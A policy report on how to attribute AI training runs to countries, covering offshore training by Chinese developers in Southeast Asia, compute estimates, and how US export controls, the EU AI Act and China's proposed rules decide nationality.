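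The five documented cases show that training abroad happens, but not how often. They come mostly from universities, non-profits and holders of public computing grants, who usually acknowledge the machine they used. Commercial laboratories that rent chips do not usually do this, and may prefer to hide their suppliers from competitors. All five models were trained with less than a tenth of 10^25 FLOP, so they also provide little evidence about the largest runs.

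### Territory, owner and chip maker

Location alone does not show who controls a data center. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, distinguishes three levels (territory, data center owner and chip supplier), which can correspond to different countries for a single site.

| Site | Territory | Owner or operator | Chip designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | DayOne, Singapore | Nvidia, United States |
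| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | Oracle, United States | Nvidia, United States |
| LUMI | Finland | European public body | AMD, United States |
| Huawei Horinger | China | Huawei, China | Huawei, China |

The site in the first row is connected to three countries. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes a data center in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, with Nvidia chips equivalent to about 584,000 H100s. Its operator, DayOne, has its headquarters in Singapore. DayOne began as the international business of GDS, a Chinese data center company, so counting the company's origins would add a fourth country.

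The chip owner could add a fifth country, because a data center company often rents out only the building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own chips. The tenant may then rent those chips to a developer in yet another country. Epoch lists the chip owner at Nusajaya as unknown.

Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* lists Oracle as the owner of Nvidia chips equivalent to about 84,000 H100s on Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore. American companies supply everything there except the territory.

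Counting by owner instead of location would probably raise the American share above the 72 percent measured by location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and that figure excludes other American owners such as xAI and CoreWeave. But owning chips is not the same as using them, because most leading AI developers rent the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

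Assigning runs to the chip designer's country would give the most lopsided ranking. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are all American, and Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Almost every large run outside China would therefore count as American, as would many inside China.

At Nusajaya, Malaysia could inspect the building or cut off its electricity, Singapore could put pressure on DayOne, and the United States could restrict the supply of new chips. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) similarly distinguishes the territory where a company has its headquarters from the territory where production takes place, and concludes that neither alone establishes government control. In its data, Switzerland has nine supply chain positions through its companies and one through its territory, while Vietnam has one through its companies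 and four through its territory.

A host government could stop a foreign company's run by shutting down the data center, but it would not get the model, the engineers or replacement chips. It would also discourage other companies from building there. The location rule is therefore a poor measure of a country's ability to develop AI.

### Which countries gain and lose?

The United States gains most in the count of large-scale models. It trails China by 18 models in Epoch's September 2025 table, which attributes another 133 to the United Kingdom, other single countries or more than one country. If Chinese and American developers trained all their models at home, the United States would take the lead if 19 of those 133 had been trained in American data centers and none in Chinese ones.

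That threshold is low. Google DeepMind probably accounts for about 33 of the 133 models, and Google's largest known AI data center is in Pryor, Oklahoma. Developers in smaller countries often rent from American cloud companies, as Stable Diffusion's developers did. If American data centers had trained all 133 models, the United States would have 63 percent of the total. American developers also train some models abroad, but they would have to do so often to cancel this gain.

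Assigning runs by data center location would raise the American share of compute only slightly. American developers, including Google, already account for about 90 percent of the estimated compute in Epoch's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Assigning the French and Saudi models on that list to American data centers would raise that share to only 93 percent.

China has 10 to 15 percent of AI chips, which is far below its 37 percent of large-scale models but above its 7 percent of the compute in the mid-2025 list. Both differences are plausible, because many Chinese models are small and Chinese companies also need chips to serve hundreds of millions of users at home.

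The United Kingdom probably loses the most, relative to its size. Most of its models come from DeepMind, and assigning those to the countries where Google keeps its chips might leave it with almost none. Finland and Spain gain from their public supercomputers. Spain has no entry of its own in Our World in Data's list of countries with large-scale models, but EuroLLM-9B would give it one.

Malaysia and Indonesia are also missing from that list, and they could gain far more. At 40 percent efficiency, the chips at Batam could perform 10^25 FLOP in about three and a half days. Those at Nusajaya could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as was used to train Grok 4, in about 25 days if one customer could use them all together. One run of that size would give Malaysia about six times the combined compute of the four Chinese models in the mid-2025 list.

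No public source confirms that any developer has carried out a large training run at Nusajaya, in the Malaysian state of Johor, but the site has the capacity. An earlier version of Epoch AI's data center list ranked it fifth in the world by power, and it has at least five times the computing capacity of Huawei's site in Horinger. Fortune (2025) found American, Japanese and Chinese companies investing in Johor, and linked the boom to language models. A training run can take place almost anywhere with enough power, unlike many older online services, which had to be close to their users.

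The Gulf states would lose some of their existing models but might gain larger ones. Jais would be reassigned to the United States, and Falcon might be too. But Epoch AI's cluster data includes plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 is to build and operate with American companies. The 99 sites on Epoch's current list total about 20 gigawatts. OpenAI is expected to use 1 gigawatt of the campus, and any model it trained there would be American under the headquarters rule and Emirati under the location rule.

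Saudi Arabia's plans include up to 500 megawatts for the state-backed company Humain and a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Neom, a new development on the Red Sea. Epoch treats the completion dates, which run as late as 2031, as rough guesses. Even if the Gulf projects are finished on time, their effect on the ranking will depend on whether tenants use them for training or mainly for serving customers in the region.

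## How much Chinese training takes place outside China?

No public source shows how much of their training Chinese companies do abroad. The available estimates cover AI chips used for any purpose. By these estimates, foreign data centers, mostly in Southeast Asia, hold between a fifth and a little over a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies in 2026. According to press reports, Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models there. This could change the ranking of countries, because China would lose its lead in Epoch AI's count of large-scale models if its companies had trained just 19 of their 169 models abroad.

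### The reports in order of date

Offshore training means a company trains models in data centers outside the country where it is headquartered. Most of the evidence for it comes from journalists' unnamed sources. Much of this evidence shows only that a Chinese company rents chips abroad, and the company may be using them to serve foreign customers rather than to train models.

In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an early 2025 ChinaTalk interview about US chip rules, the chip analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance as a top customer of the Oracle and Google clouds. His claim is evidence that ByteDance rents computing power from them, but not that it trains models on it.

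The Wall Street Journal reported a clearer case in June 2025. According to Asia Times' summary of the report, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data center. The Journal found no apparent breach of the law. *Beyond the Matrix*, a blog post from the think tank CSIS, says the engineers "smuggled" the drives, but that word is probably too strong because the post relies on the same Journal report.

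The most important report, from November 2025, is the Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a reprint of a Financial Times article. Two people with direct knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. Chinese companies typically leased the capacity from non-Chinese operators. DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China. None of the three companies responded to the newspaper's questions.

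*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, summarises two reports from late 2025 that include chip counts. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train systems for finance and science. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, which are also Blackwell chips.

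In early 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was getting B200s through a cloud company in Malaysia, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*. By May, Tan judged that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in Southeast Asia. Tan's claim goes further than the Financial Times's reporting, but it is an analyst's interpretation of the evidence and not a new disclosure.

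On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, "possibly for training its AI models", as quoted in China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). He presented the training only as a possibility, and he cited US government information without publishing it. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 five days earlier, and that model probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. If Moonshot trained it in Thailand, one of the largest known runs by a Chinese company took place in a country with no entry in Our World in Data's list.

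*Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, November 2026) described the company's search for capacity from neoclouds, which are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Later that month, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* (The Information, November 2026) reported that Moonshot then dropped a plan to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cited people who said that if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from the usual six months to a year or longer.

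The best evidence from a company came from Tencent's president, Martin Lau, on an earnings call the same month. According to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), Lau said the US rule would probably affect the training timelines of Tencent's next models. Tencent therefore probably trains abroad or had planned to. But the rule could also affect training indirectly, if Tencent had to move other work back to China and run it on chips it would have used for training.

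### How large a run could these chips carry out?

Tan notes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. They are still more than enough to produce a model that Epoch AI would count. The table is based on the assumptions that a B200 has 2.5 times the performance of an H100, that the chips run at 40 percent of their maximum speed, and that each server in Malaysia had eight H100s.

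| Arrangement | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^23 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for a run like Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 servers in Malaysia | 2,400 | 29 hours | 4 months | 16 years |
| INF Tech in Indonesia | 5,750 | 12 hours | 7 weeks | 7 years |
| Tencent in Japan | 37,500 | 2 hours | 8 days | 13 months |

A count of models above 10^23 FLOP is therefore very sensitive to offshore training. A company could move a large-scale model from China's total to Indonesia's by training it on a small cluster rented in Indonesia for a weekend. China's share of compute depends on much bigger sites, and less is known about them.

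### Why train abroad?

Chinese companies train models abroad mainly to get access to Nvidia's best chips. US rules bar companies from exporting these chips to China, but until November 2026 they generally did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in other countries. Sources told the Financial Times that offshore training rose steadily after April 2025, when the United States moved to restrict sales of the weaker H20 chip as well.

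Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center company GDS, described the process to Asia Times. A company can't import the chips, but it can send its data abroad, train the model there and bring the model back. (Wojtaszek also sits on the board of DayOne, which operates the large site in Johor and in which GDS still has a 25 percent stake, so he knows the business well and has an interest in it.)

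China's own policy has added to the demand. When the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, Chinese authorities asked large technology companies to consider domestic chips first. Asia Times reports that many companies looked for Nvidia chips abroad as a result.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in the United States, which was legal when Tan wrote in May 2026. Tan thinks they mostly preferred other countries because the US government can more easily collect intelligence on what happens in American data centers. If that is right, few Chinese runs count toward the US share under the location rule, and those trained abroad count mostly toward the shares of Southeast Asia and Japan.

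### What keeps training in China?

One constraint on training abroad is that Chinese technology companies may not move private data out of the country, according to the Financial Times' sources. A developer adapting a model to a Chinese bank's customer records, for example, has to do that training in China. The restriction matters less for the first and largest stage of training, which relies heavily on public text.

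Some companies also have enough chips in China. DeepSeek bought a sizeable stock of Nvidia chips before the US bans took effect, and Huawei has stationed engineers at DeepSeek's Hangzhou headquarters to help it use Chinese chips. Other developers increasingly use Chinese chips to run finished models, which leaves more of their Nvidia chips in China free for training.

Distance is less clearly an obstacle. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that connection delays probably prevent Chinese companies from using foreign chips for large training runs. A reader commented that data rules were the bigger barrier, which is probably right. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data center, and the company has to send only the training data in and the finished model out. At four bytes each, Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens would take up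 about 62 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives.

A better objection is that rented chips may be scattered over many sites. Ten clusters of 2,000 chips in five countries add up to 20,000 chips, but a company can't easily train one model across them.

### How much computing power do they use abroad?

In spring 2026, ChinaTalk estimated how many chips Chinese companies could use, counting every source it could find. They had about 460,000 H100-equivalents from legal purchases, 452,000 from smuggling and 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers. They could use another 1,026,000 in foreign data centers, the largest single source at 36 percent of the total.

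The figure for foreign data centers is also the least certain of the four. It comes from a simulation that draws thousands of random values from plausible ranges for each known project, with a multiplier for undiscovered projects. The simulation gives a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and most of the uncertainty comes from a large ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. If the other three sources stay fixed, that range puts between 25 and 50 percent of the total abroad.

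King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper limit counts all chips available for commercial rent. To calculate it, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that don't rent them out and chips reserved for leading American laboratories. The lower limit comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably near it.

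The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, published the newest estimate in October 2026. ServerNews, a Russian trade publication, reports the estimate's main figures.

| Estimate | Used from abroad (million H100-equivalents) | Total available to Chinese companies | Share abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 22% |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for end of 2027 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 32% |

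Both estimates for 2026 put the amount abroad at 1 million, but their totals differ. Part of the difference may be due to timing, since Chinese companies kept adding chips between spring and October. The matching figures are only weak evidence that 1 million is right, because anyone estimating rented capacity has to start from the same few press reports.

Chinese companies also own chips abroad, which complicates attribution. The United States clarified in May 2026 that its licence rules also cover foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. *The U.S. is closing a loophole that let Chinese firms buy Nvidia* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that a source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that such companies had bought hundreds of thousands of chips in the preceding year. A training run on such chips in Malaysia would be Malaysian by location but Chinese by chip owner. ChinaTalk's figure includes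 some clusters that Chinese companies built abroad, but it is unclear how many of these purchases it covers.

Company accounts so far provide little evidence of how much training takes place abroad. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) on capital investment from July to September 2026, but that figure covers the whole company. It would also exclude most rented chips, because those are usually another company's investment.

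None of these estimates covers training alone. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* does separate training from other uses, but it doesn't divide it by location. It starts from the 2.8 million hours of chip time that DeepSeek reported for V3 and adds 50 percent for likely underreporting. It then scales this up to five large developers, ten medium-sized ones and several state bodies, including failed runs and experiments. The result is about 298 million H100-hours a year. If training clusters are busy for 2,336 hours a year, this requires:

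298 million / 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100-equivalents

The 1 million H100-equivalents abroad are eight times the training estimate. Even if that estimate is several times too low, Chinese companies could in principle do all their training abroad, or do none of it there and use the chips there only for other work. So we can infer very little about the fraction of training done abroad from the 22 or 36 percent of capacity located there.

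The reported delay allows a rough guess at how much of Moonshot's computing power is abroad. If the time between its releases depends entirely on computing power, and losing its foreign chips would double that time from six months to twelve, then half of its computing power is abroad. If only three of the six months depend on computing power, the loss would stretch those three months to nine, which means two thirds is abroad. Both figures rely on unnamed sources' account of the company's expectations, and Moonshot is probably more dependent on foreign chips than most Chinese developers. Still, the estimates suggest that the fraction is large for at least one leading developer.

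### What offshore training does to China's share

Let s be the share of the world's training compute that Chinese developers use, and x the fraction of it that they use abroad. If foreign developers do no large training runs in China, which is probably close to the truth, then:

China's share by location = s(1 − x)

A host country that gets a fraction h of the offshore training gains s × x × h.

According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies have access to 2.8 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, or 14 percent, and 36 percent of their capacity is abroad. China's share by location is therefore about 9 percent (14 × 0.64), close to Epoch AI's estimate of 10 percent.

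For training, s can be set to 7 percent, Chinese developers' share of the mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP. The values of x below are illustrative, as is the assumption that Malaysia hosts 60 percent of the offshore training.

| Fraction trained abroad (x) | China by headquarters | China by location | All host countries | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 6.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 7% | 4.2% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
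| 80% | 7% | 1.4% | 5.6% | 3.4% |

In the middle row, Malaysia would pass Saudi Arabia, which has about 1 percent of the compute in the list. In the last row, Malaysia would pass both France and China. The United States would stay far ahead in every case.

The list has so few Chinese runs that the location of one can greatly change the share of Chinese compute used abroad. ByteDance's Doubao-pro accounts for roughly 30 percent of the Chinese compute in the list. If ByteDance had trained it in Malaysia, China's share would fall from 7 to 5 percent and Malaysia would have 2 percent. This example is hypothetical, since the Financial Times' report concerns later models.

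The ranking by number of models is more likely to change at the top, because China leads the United States by only 18 large-scale models in Epoch AI's table. If models were counted where they were trained, the United States would move ahead if 19 of China's models had been trained in third countries. Ten would be enough if they had been trained in the United States, because each would lower China's count by one and raise the US count by one.

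Of China's 169 models, 107 came out before 2025, too early to be part of the recent wave. If Chinese developers trained all 107 at home, 19 models trained abroad would be 31 percent of the 62 released in 2025. This is possible, since Alibaba and ByteDance release many models, but the public reports don't name any of the 62.

Offshore training could reduce China's total of notable models without changing its rank. If Alibaba had trained all 11 of its notable models of 2025 abroad, China would still have 19, well ahead of South Korea's 5. If a single host country were credited with all 11, it would rank third.

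The Megaspeed case could move some runs in the opposite direction. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed as a Singapore company that provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have been sent on from there, and Malaysia is also investigating re-exports. If the chips are in China, the location rule also counts any runs on them as Chinese, and x is lower than the chips' official destination suggests.

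### Are these runs Chinese?

The argument for calling these overseas runs Chinese is the usual one for the headquarters rule, that a Chinese company controls the run and owns the finished model. The engineers may never leave Beijing, and the host country gets rent, some jobs and a large electricity customer. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data centers outside the United States and concluded that building them locally does not guarantee digital sovereignty if foreign entities run them. The case for calling a model Malaysian is even weaker when it is trained in a Malaysian data center with a Singaporean operator and a Chinese tenant.

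Others see the same runs as a sign of dependence. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told the Associated Press that Chinese companies are "still heavily dependent" on Nvidia's most advanced chips. The Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to supply about 65 percent of the computing power available to Chinese companies in 2027. Counting runs by headquarters hides this dependence, because a model that Moonshot trained on rented chips in Thailand counts the same as one that DeepSeek trained on its own chips in Hangzhou.

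The events of November 2026 support the second reading. A single US rule led Moonshot to drop a foreign deal and Tencent to expect delays. Companies with a secure supply at home would have been less affected.

American policymakers disagree about whether this dependence is useful to the United States. Tan reports Nvidia's argument that access to American chips ties foreign developers to American technology. The US government can also threaten to withdraw that access, and may also learn from it what Chinese developers are doing. Supporters of restrictions reply that rented chips help Chinese companies catch up and take customers from American ones. Both sides assume that the finished models are Chinese.

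The location rule doesn't measure dependence very well either. It would attribute Moonshot's runs to Thailand, which doesn't make the chips, and count DeepSeek's runs as fully Chinese, although DeepSeek has also used Nvidia chips. Location does show how quickly another government could interfere. DeepSeek can keep using the chips it already has, whereas a company that rents abroad can lose access within days. A ranking could give China's share by headquarters and state how much of it comes from foreign data centers.

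Some published comparisons mix the two rules without making this obvious. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares the chips installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, wherever it is. This is a reasonable way to judge how much each side could do, but a chip in Texas with a Chinese customer would count for both countries.

### Will offshore training continue?

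In the weeks after the US rule of November 2026, Chinese companies expected to have less foreign computing power. Lau said the effect on advanced computing would be the same "no matter when you actually started leasing" abroad. This suggests that existing contracts offer little protection, even though Tan had found that Chinese customers reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. Alibaba said more cautiously that the rule could affect some of its data center plans abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences.

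Zhipu AI had hoped to finish training and release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026. The new restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to a person who spoke to The Business Times. The model was already behind schedule for other reasons, so only part of the delay is evidence that the company relies on foreign chips.

Before the rule came out, the Institute for Progress forecast 2.8 million H100-equivalents abroad by the end of 2027. That figure now looks too high unless enforcement is weak.

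Rhodium Group estimated that American capacity in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese companies have, instead of 6 times, if the United States strictly enforces limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws permission to sell H200s to China. With American capacity unchanged, about half of the Chinese total would depend on remote access, smuggling and H200 sales combined. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending mainly on how many chips China makes itself.

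In Rhodium's other scenario, Chinese companies keep their access but have to go through large American cloud companies. The ratio would fall from 7 in 2027 to between 3 and 5 in 2030. Offshore training would continue, perhaps in different countries, depending on which data centers the American companies chose. Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between the two scenarios is most likely.

If Chinese developers could no longer train abroad, China's share of training compute would fall when counted by headquarters but barely change when counted by location. In the middle row of the earlier table, Chinese developers have 7 percent of training compute and use 40 percent of it abroad. If they lost all of their compute abroad and could not replace it, China's share by headquarters would fall from 7 to 4.3 percent. Its share by location would rise slightly, from 4.2 to 4.3 percent, because the world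 total would be smaller.

Malaysia and Indonesia would lose the Chinese runs but could keep the data centers busy. By late November, data centers in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, according to a Business Times headline. If those customers trained models there, the host countries would keep their place in a ranking by location, but the runs would count as American under the headquarters rule.

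## How do export controls and AI laws decide whose run it is?

US export controls, the EU's AI Act and China's proposed export rules have different tests for which companies or models they cover. The United States goes by where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. The EU goes by where the developer offers the model, and China's proposal concerns technology that leaves China. All three can apply to the same training run. That would be double counting in a ranking, but each government only has to decide whether its own law applies.

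### The US ultimate-parent test

The first US controls on AI chips, from October 2022, depended mainly on where the chips were going. A Chinese company could therefore have chips delivered to a subsidiary in another country. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since 17 November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose head office or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company receiving them is elsewhere.

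An exporter can apply the test in three steps:

1. Check whether the export rules cover the chip or server. They cover Nvidia's H100, for example.
2. Find the customer's head office. If it is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, the exporter needs a licence.
3. If the head office is somewhere else, follow the chain of ownership up to the top company. If that company's head office is in one of those countries, the exporter also needs a licence.

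Either fact is enough, so the test covers more companies than the headquarters rule or the ultimate-parent rule alone. Suppose an American company owns a research subsidiary with its own head office in Beijing. The subsidiary's models would count as American under the ultimate-parent rule, but a supplier would still need a licence to send the subsidiary H100s.

The test, which uses headquarters, also resolves two questions that complicate the published rankings. For US export controls, China includes Hong Kong, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). SenseTime is therefore Chinese whether its headquarters are in Hong Kong or on the mainland. Alibaba's and ByteDance's Cayman Islands registrations do not exempt them.

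Under the test, as under the headquarters rule, a company would apparently no longer count as Chinese if it really moved its head office to Singapore and had no Chinese parent.

### Was the test in force in 2025 and 2026?

For about a year, exporters could not be sure that the test still applied to the most powerful chips. The confusion began in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a worldwide licence requirement for these chips in its *AI Diffusion Rule*, with exceptions for trusted countries and companies. BIS moved the older requirement for Chinese-owned companies into the same part of the regulations.

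In May 2025, under a new administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) describes the confusion that followed. Exporters asked whether the older test had lapsed along with the rule that now contained it. On 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress.

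BIS answered the exporters on 31 May 2026. It said the test was older than the Diffusion Rule and still applied. BIS had stopped enforcement, it said, only for chips going to other companies. "Bona fide operators" of data centers could keep using the chips they had until further notice, but BIS did not define the term.

In the meantime, some suppliers may have treated Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Southeast Asia as ordinary local customers. That would help explain how those subsidiaries reportedly bought hundreds of thousands of chips.

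The Diffusion Rule also came close to assigning a nationality to training runs. It warned cloud companies about helping to train certain powerful models for customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside a list of trusted countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) saw a "substantial risk" that the finished model would be exported to a country that required a licence. A cloud company training such a model in Texas for a customer in Abu Dhabi would have had to assume that the model might end up abroad. BIS has since deleted this warning, according to an investor newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

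### From receiving chips to using them

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid the ultimate-parent test by renting chips from a data center company with no Chinese parent. The supplier sent the chips to the data center company, and the nationality of that company's customers generally did not matter. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

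The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already required some information about remote users under a January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which changed how it reviews licence applications for certain chips. According to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters have to give BIS a list of intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is there. This test differs slightly from the one for buyers because it uses the user's location instead of its headquarters.

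The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) then made the user's nationality a reason to require a licence. The licence still covers the export, re-export or in-country transfer of chips. But a supplier now also needs one if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The stated aim is to make it harder for such companies to train advanced models on American chips.

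The restrictions can apply to a data center in any foreign country, depending on where its customers are headquartered. A data center in Norway is covered if it serves enough Chinese demand. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the restrictions apply to data centers in embargoed countries, but that confuses the customer's headquarters with the data center's location.

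Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt. A Chinese company may therefore be able to rent chips in Malaysia to recommend videos to its users without its supplier getting a licence, but the supplier would need one if the company trained a language model on the same chips.

Reports also differ on when the rule took effect. The correct date is 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The rule's text says it takes effect on publication, and Morrison Foerster gives the same date. Tang wrote on 16 November that the rule "took effect immediately". BIS had dated its press release 15 November and filed the rule for public inspection the next day.

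### How much computing power is "significant"?

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,800). The rule's summary uses the plural "companies", so BIS probably adds up the computing power of all the Chinese customers at a site.

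At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would need over 50 years for a run the size of Grok 4's, about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, and about four months for a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. They would need only four days to reach 10^23 FLOP, the minimum for a large-scale model. The rule could therefore reduce China's share of training compute but have little effect on its count of large-scale models, because a company could train dozens of the smallest ones a year without reaching the threshold.

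A company can't simply divide a large run among many small sites to avoid export controls, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Training one model across several sites would probably require that kind of link.

The rule can also require a licence when a data center that bought chips for local customers later rents them to a Chinese developer above the threshold. Data centers that were already serving such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. After that they "face future export restrictions", which could make it hard for them to buy more American chips.

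BIS makes claims about whether data centers could legally give Chinese companies remote access before the new rule, and Morrison Foerster also calls some of these claims "contestable". Operators may therefore disagree with BIS about whether some past offshore training was legal. Most lawyers and analysts had treated renting as permitted.

### What data centers have to find out

Tang reported that data centers serving companies from the embargoed countries must identify their end users. According to the rule's summary, they must conduct "robust due diligence" on customers, including "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in those countries. A data center therefore has to investigate its customers, but this duty doesn't include regularly sending BIS a list of them. BIS will probably learn most about users from licence applications.

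Ownership can be hard to judge. The licence test concerns a single ultimate parent, but the investigation must also cover indirect ownership and control, which could include a large minority stake. A company with several Chinese shareholders and no parent might need closer checks even if it doesn't count as Chinese under the test.

The same rule also requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This requirement depends on where the chips go, but companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can be exempt. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says monthly reports are a condition of the exemption. The first reporting cycle began on 1 December 2026, according to Gayed.

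The rule combines the location and ultimate-parent rules. A shipment to Johor needs a licence if the recipient is a Malaysian company, but not if it is an American one. The restriction on remote access can still apply if the American company's data center mainly serves Chinese developers.

### The EU's market test

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of business, even for free. The location of the data center, the nationality of the owner and the make of the chips do not affect whether the Act applies.

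The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will be reached. It can argue that its model does not pose such a risk despite its size. Unless it succeeds, it has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. (The Act treats companies that modify another developer's model separately.)

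No published ranking uses a rule like this, and it would be a poor basis for one. Only two of the 33 models in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP came from a company headquartered in the EU, but the Act can cover any of the 33 that its developer offers there. A count of models under the Act would show what share of leading models Europeans can use, but it would give almost no information about how many they can make.

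Headquarters still matter in one respect under the EU's AI Act. Developers based outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative there before they offer a model in the EU, so that the authorities have someone to contact. A developer can stay outside the Act by keeping its model off the EU market. A Chinese company can't avoid US export controls this way, because its parent remains Chinese wherever it sells the model.

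### China's proposed export controls

In October 2026, China proposed controls on AI technology exports that would also cover deploying the technology on servers overseas. The controls would apply based on where the technology originated. A Chinese developer that moved its model or training methods to a data center in Malaysia could need permission from China as well as a supplier with an American licence.

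China had already used this approach in 2020, when it added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of export-restricted technologies. This gave it a say in any sale of TikTok's American business. China treated TikTok's algorithm as Chinese technology even though the service already had millions of users abroad.

Attribution by base model is the statistical rule closest to the proposal, because both depend on where earlier work came from. But they can give different results. If a Chinese company's staff developed a model from scratch in Singapore, there might be no technology that was exported from China, and it is unclear whether the final rules would cover such a case.

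### One run under several laws

Suppose a company called Merbau has its head office in Singapore and belongs to a corporation in Hangzhou. It trains a language model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in Johor, Malaysia, using 8,000 H100s. The run takes about ten weeks with the chips at 40 percent of their maximum speed. It counts as Singaporean under the headquarters rule, Chinese under the ultimate-parent rule and Malaysian under the location rule.

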